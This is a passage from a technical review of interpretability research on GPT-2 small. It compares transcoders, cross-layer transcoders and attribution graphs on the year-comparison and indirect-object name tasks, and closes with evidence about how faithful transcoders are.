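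This helps explain how the activity inside MLP 10 comes to depend on the start year, which the 2023 study left open. In the transcoder's version, a feature responds most to start years in a certain range, raises the scores of later years and lowers the scores of earlier ones. A small set of such features, each covering a different range, approximates greater-than.

The team also tested whether features give a shorter description than neurons. They ranked the 100 features and the 100 neurons of MLP 10 with the most variable activations. For every $k$ from 1 to 100, they set all but the top $k$ to zero and measured the probability difference. The features did better when fewer than 24 units were kept. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that level needed many more neurons. Even the complete transcoder did not recover all of the model's performance.

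Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, sharply reduced performance. This feature raises the scores of all two-digit years by about the same amount. The team suggested that this might be why it does harm, but a uniform increase shouldn't lower the probability difference by itself. Suppose right years have 60% of the probability, wrong years 20% and other tokens 20%, a difference of 40 points between right and wrong years. Doubling the odds of every year relative to the other tokens changes these to about 67%, 22% and 11%, which raises the difference to 44 points. The harm probably had another cause, such as the final layer normalisation, which shrinks every other contribution when a large vector is added to the stream, or MLP 11, which takes MLP 10's output as part of its input. The other features performed better without feature 5315, so one poor feature can distort a circuit that otherwise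 looks clean.

Two details of the test favor the features. The test used the neurons with the most variable activations, but a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the scores of years. Hanna and colleagues had instead ranked neurons by their effect when patched. The probability difference is also almost as high for a rough boundary as for a sharp one. The algebra showing that a perfectly sharp boundary needs at least 97 neurons applies to features as well, so a handful of them can only give a rough version of greater-than.

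### Cross-layer transcoders and Goodfire's replication

The late MLPs work on the comparison in steps, and separate transcoders for each layer may represent one signal as several features, one for each MLP that strengthens it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder to shorten such chains. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

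$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{l}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{k}$$

JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. The vector $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ approximates the MLP output at layer $l$ by summing contributions from features at layer $l$ and all earlier layers. The loss is the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

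The team at Anthropic used these features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. They replaced the MLPs with the features, added an error term for whatever the features miss on that prompt, and fixed the attention patterns and the scale of layer normalization at their recorded values. The resulting network gives exactly the model's outputs on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An edge's weight is again the earlier feature's activation times a connection strength. Since a short prompt can produce millions of edges, an algorithm prunes the graph, typically removing about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behavior explained by about 20%.

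Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. The error terms make the imitation look better than it is. When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model without these terms, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features per layer, and tested it on the year task. They drew the graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and found a dense flow of features from the "11" to the final position. For each of the ten most likely answers they took the 16 features with the largest contributions, then measured how those features affect every end year when the start year changes.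 These are some of the features they described:

| Feature | Start years with an effect | End years it favors |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, against the task |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

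Feature 425104, in layer 8, contributed most to the answer "18". On ordinary text it fires before larger years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. In the year task it promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. It favors years that are correct for a war that began in 1711, but it does so without comparing years, much as neuron A in the three-bin example always favored later years.

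A graph drawn from a single prompt can't distinguish a feature of this kind from one that performs a comparison, because both raise the scores of the right answers on that prompt. Goodfire acknowledged that combining several prompts might remove distracting features and leave a cleaner circuit. The team also relied on each feature's contribution to the scores and did not remove features to see whether the answers changed.

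The replication gives mixed evidence on a question Hanna and colleagues couldn't settle, whether the MLPs apply a general idea of "greater than" or look up likely years. Some features respond to one start year or a range of nine, which is closer to a lookup table than to a general comparison. Another feature favors multiples of five, and the parity feature also fires in phrases such as "pros and cons", before the second half of a contrasting pair. Goodfire found no clear counterparts to these in the 2023 results. But some features fire before the larger number in lists of prices and measurements as well as dates, as a more general mechanism would.

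### The name task with features as nodes

Ge and colleagues applied transcoders to the name task, together with sparse autoencoders for the attention layers. Their search works backwards from the score of the right name, rating each feature by its activation times its effect on that score. It drops low-rated features before moving to earlier layers, so a feature gets no credit for effects that pass through an excluded feature. They evaluated circuits by adding up contributions without knocking anything out, which avoids the problem of backup heads taking over.

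The features largely matched the published head classes. Those that copy the name came from Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, and those that carry the repetition signal came from Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9. Features at the final "to" that decide which name to look for came from heads 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10, and features that record the previous word came from heads 2.2, 3.2 and 4.1. Seven of these ten heads are in the same classes in Wang and colleagues' list, and the other three, 7.6, 3.2 and 4.1, are not on the list. The Negative Name Movers are missing because the search keeps only features that score above a positive threshold.

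The new finding came from comparing the two possible orders of the names. When the prompt begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the features suggest these steps:

1. At "Mary", a "consecutive entity" feature records that this is a name that comes after "and".
2. At the second "John", induction features retrieve the fact that "and" followed the first "John".
3. At the final "to", another feature uses this information to look for the name after "and".
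4. The Name Movers find the consecutive-entity feature in the key at "Mary", attend there and copy the name.

When "Mary" comes first, this description no longer fits. Instead, a "centered entity" feature marks the name as important at its first mention, and the Name Movers attend to the name based on that feature. The same heads rely on different features in the two cases.

Wang and colleagues had traced only the queries of the Name Movers. They reasoned that the keys come from early in the sentence and were unlikely to hold much task-specific information. Their methods would also have made such information hard to see. In a template with fixed name positions, the second name follows "and" in every prompt, so averaging over the template preserves the consecutive-entity feature. Patching from another prompt of the same template also preserves it.

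The feature may also help explain the position signal, which Wang and colleagues suspected encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". A signal that means "the name after 'and'" would have a similar effect, and lengthening the start of the prompt would not change it either. This reading is tentative, because Ge and colleagues analyzed only two prompts in detail, called their interpretation "non-rigorous" and warned that it might not hold for other inputs.

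Ge and colleagues describe the feature as a mixture of features for "Mary" and features that record a preceding "and". Heads in layers 2 to 4 write the record of the preceding word, so the model must complete the mixture no earlier than layer 2 and before the Name Movers read it in layer 9. This doesn't show whether an MLP or an attention layer combines the features. An MLP is well suited to detecting a name and a preceding "and" together, but that isn't evidence that one does so here. So this discovery doesn't show that leaving out the MLPs hid the feature. Tracing the keys with the original head-only method, on prompts with a different sentence structure, might have found at least the heads that feed it.

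Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked instead at prompts on which GPT-2 small fails. They generated 300 prompts, varying the names, the place and the object, and the model got 79.7% right. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. In four other random sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75%.

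They recorded the stream as it entered layer 8 and split it into 24,576 features with a sparse autoencoder. The feature most strongly associated with failure, labeled "cryptographic keys", was on average 56 times more active on failed prompts than on successful ones. Removing it did not help, which counts against the explanation that the model mistakes household kels for cryptographic ones and loses track of the names. The model got two of the 45 prompts right without the feature and three with it. In the other four sets of prompts, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure. A classifier that used the raw stream predicted failures as well as one that used the top 100 features.

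This is a reason not to treat a feature's label as an explanation. It is little evidence about heads and MLPs, because both write to the stream that the autoencoder reads. The number of failures also depends on how the task is scored. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as right only if the model's first word was the correct name, whereas Wang and colleagues' 99.3% only required the correct name to score higher than the wrong one. A model that continues "gave the keys to" with "the" fails the stricter test but may pass the other. If many of the failures are of this kind, they concern how the model comes to expect a name. The logit difference doesn't measure that, and the MLPs may contribute to it.

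### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Head-only circuits explained where heads attend but left the MLPs running unexamined. Attribution graphs trace features through every MLP but take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues write that the graphs account for the information that moves between tokens, "but not why the model moved that information". The method of Dunefsky and colleagues has the same limit.

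In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost none from "National". The team hypothesizes that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend.

The gap matters little for the year task, because the decisive step happens in the MLPs, which the graph covers. It would matter much more for the name task. A graph holds attention patterns constant, as relevance patching does, so it would leave out most of what the S-Inhibition Heads do. It would show the Name Movers copying "Mary" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

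Ge and colleagues had already used a way to fill this gap. A head's attention score is a product of the stream at two positions, and the stream at each position is roughly a sum of features. Multiplying out the sums splits the score into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{p}\sum_{q} z_{i,p}\,\big(d_p^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_q\big)\, z_{j,q}$$

Here $z_{i,p}$ is the activation of feature $p$ at the attending position $i$, and $z_{j,q}$ is the activation of feature $q$ at the position $j$ being attended to. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. Like the connections between transcoder features, the term in brackets doesn't depend on the text.

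They tried this on induction head 5.1, in a text that mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", the head attends to the "M" that followed the first. The largest terms paired a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature at the earlier "M" indicating that the previous word was "Web". The "Web" features came from MLPs 0 and 1, and the information about the previous word came from a head in layer 2. MLP outputs therefore partly determine where this head attends. A diagram that connects only the two heads shows the route accurately but omits the features that make the match possible.

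Once the team has explained one attention score, it can trace its features further back and explain the attention scores behind them. This can produce many terms, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for every head. The split also accounts only for the score before the softmax, while a head's final weight on one token depends on the scores of all the others.

### Doubts about transcoders

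The evidence that transcoders imitate MLPs well comes largely from small models. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced the MLP's output with the output of each and measured how much worse the model predicted text. At equal sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders. But in the larger Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that transcoders worsened predictions more than autoencoders did.

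They listed several possible reasons. Transcoders may scale less well or cope less well with Gemma's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. JumpReLU and other training details may help autoencoders more than transcoders. One of the two teams may also have made an error in its code. The comparison matters less for circuit analysis than it seems, because an autoencoder on an MLP's output still can't show how the MLP computes that output from its input. But it does mean that circuits found with transcoders in a larger model may rest on a poorer imitation of its MLPs.

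Transcoder quality also varies by layer within GPT-2 small. Removing an MLP makes the model worse at predicting text, and Ge and colleagues measured how much of that loss their transcoder recovers. It recovers 99.7% for MLP0 but only 77% to 82% for MLPs 9, 10 and 11, which make the comparison in the year task.

Transcoders may partly relearn what is already in the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features that are "neurons in disguise", whose encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the same directions as the input and output weights of a single neuron. These features are a minority of each transcoder, but they fire often, and in late layers they account for over half of all feature activations.

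Three further tests suggest that the other features are less reliable:

- The team trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 128,000 features, about 16,500 features appeared in both, and 11,100 of those were neuron features.
- They compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in the input. The agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached the same level, and the remaining features only about 0.05.
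- In one type of transcoder, many of the remaining features had moved little from their random starting weights during training.

This agrees with the finding by Arora and colleagues that neurons can serve as sparse circuit nodes. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only when they fire strongly, and are harder to interpret across their whole range of activity. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The transcoder feature chosen for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did. Transcoders may therefore help more in early layers, where MLPs seem to assemble tokens into words, than in late ones.

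It is unclear how far this applies to the year task, because GPT-2 small wasn't among the models studied and its MLPs aren't gated. Some of the MLP 10 features could be close copies of neurons. But a handful of the features outperformed the same number of neurons, so if they are useful there, that is probably because some of them combine several neurons.

Cross-layer transcoders can also show one step where the model takes two, even when they imitate its output accurately. Suppose that MLP 8 prepares a signal and MLP 9 turns it into the answer. A cross-layer feature that reads the stream at layer 8 can learn to write MLP 9's output directly. In a preliminary check of two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They took this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the model's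 own computation, but described the evidence as limited. A feature that resembles no single neuron could also represent something real that is spread over many.

The year task is a good place to look for this error because Hanna and colleagues had already separated the steps and found that MLP 8 mostly prepares input for the MLPs above it. In Goodfire's graph, the largest contribution to the answer "18" comes from a feature that reads the stream at layer 8 and favors later years. The researchers summed the feature's writes to layers 8 to 11, so their result doesn't show which MLP produces the preference. The 2023 patching experiments are still the better evidence for the order of the steps.
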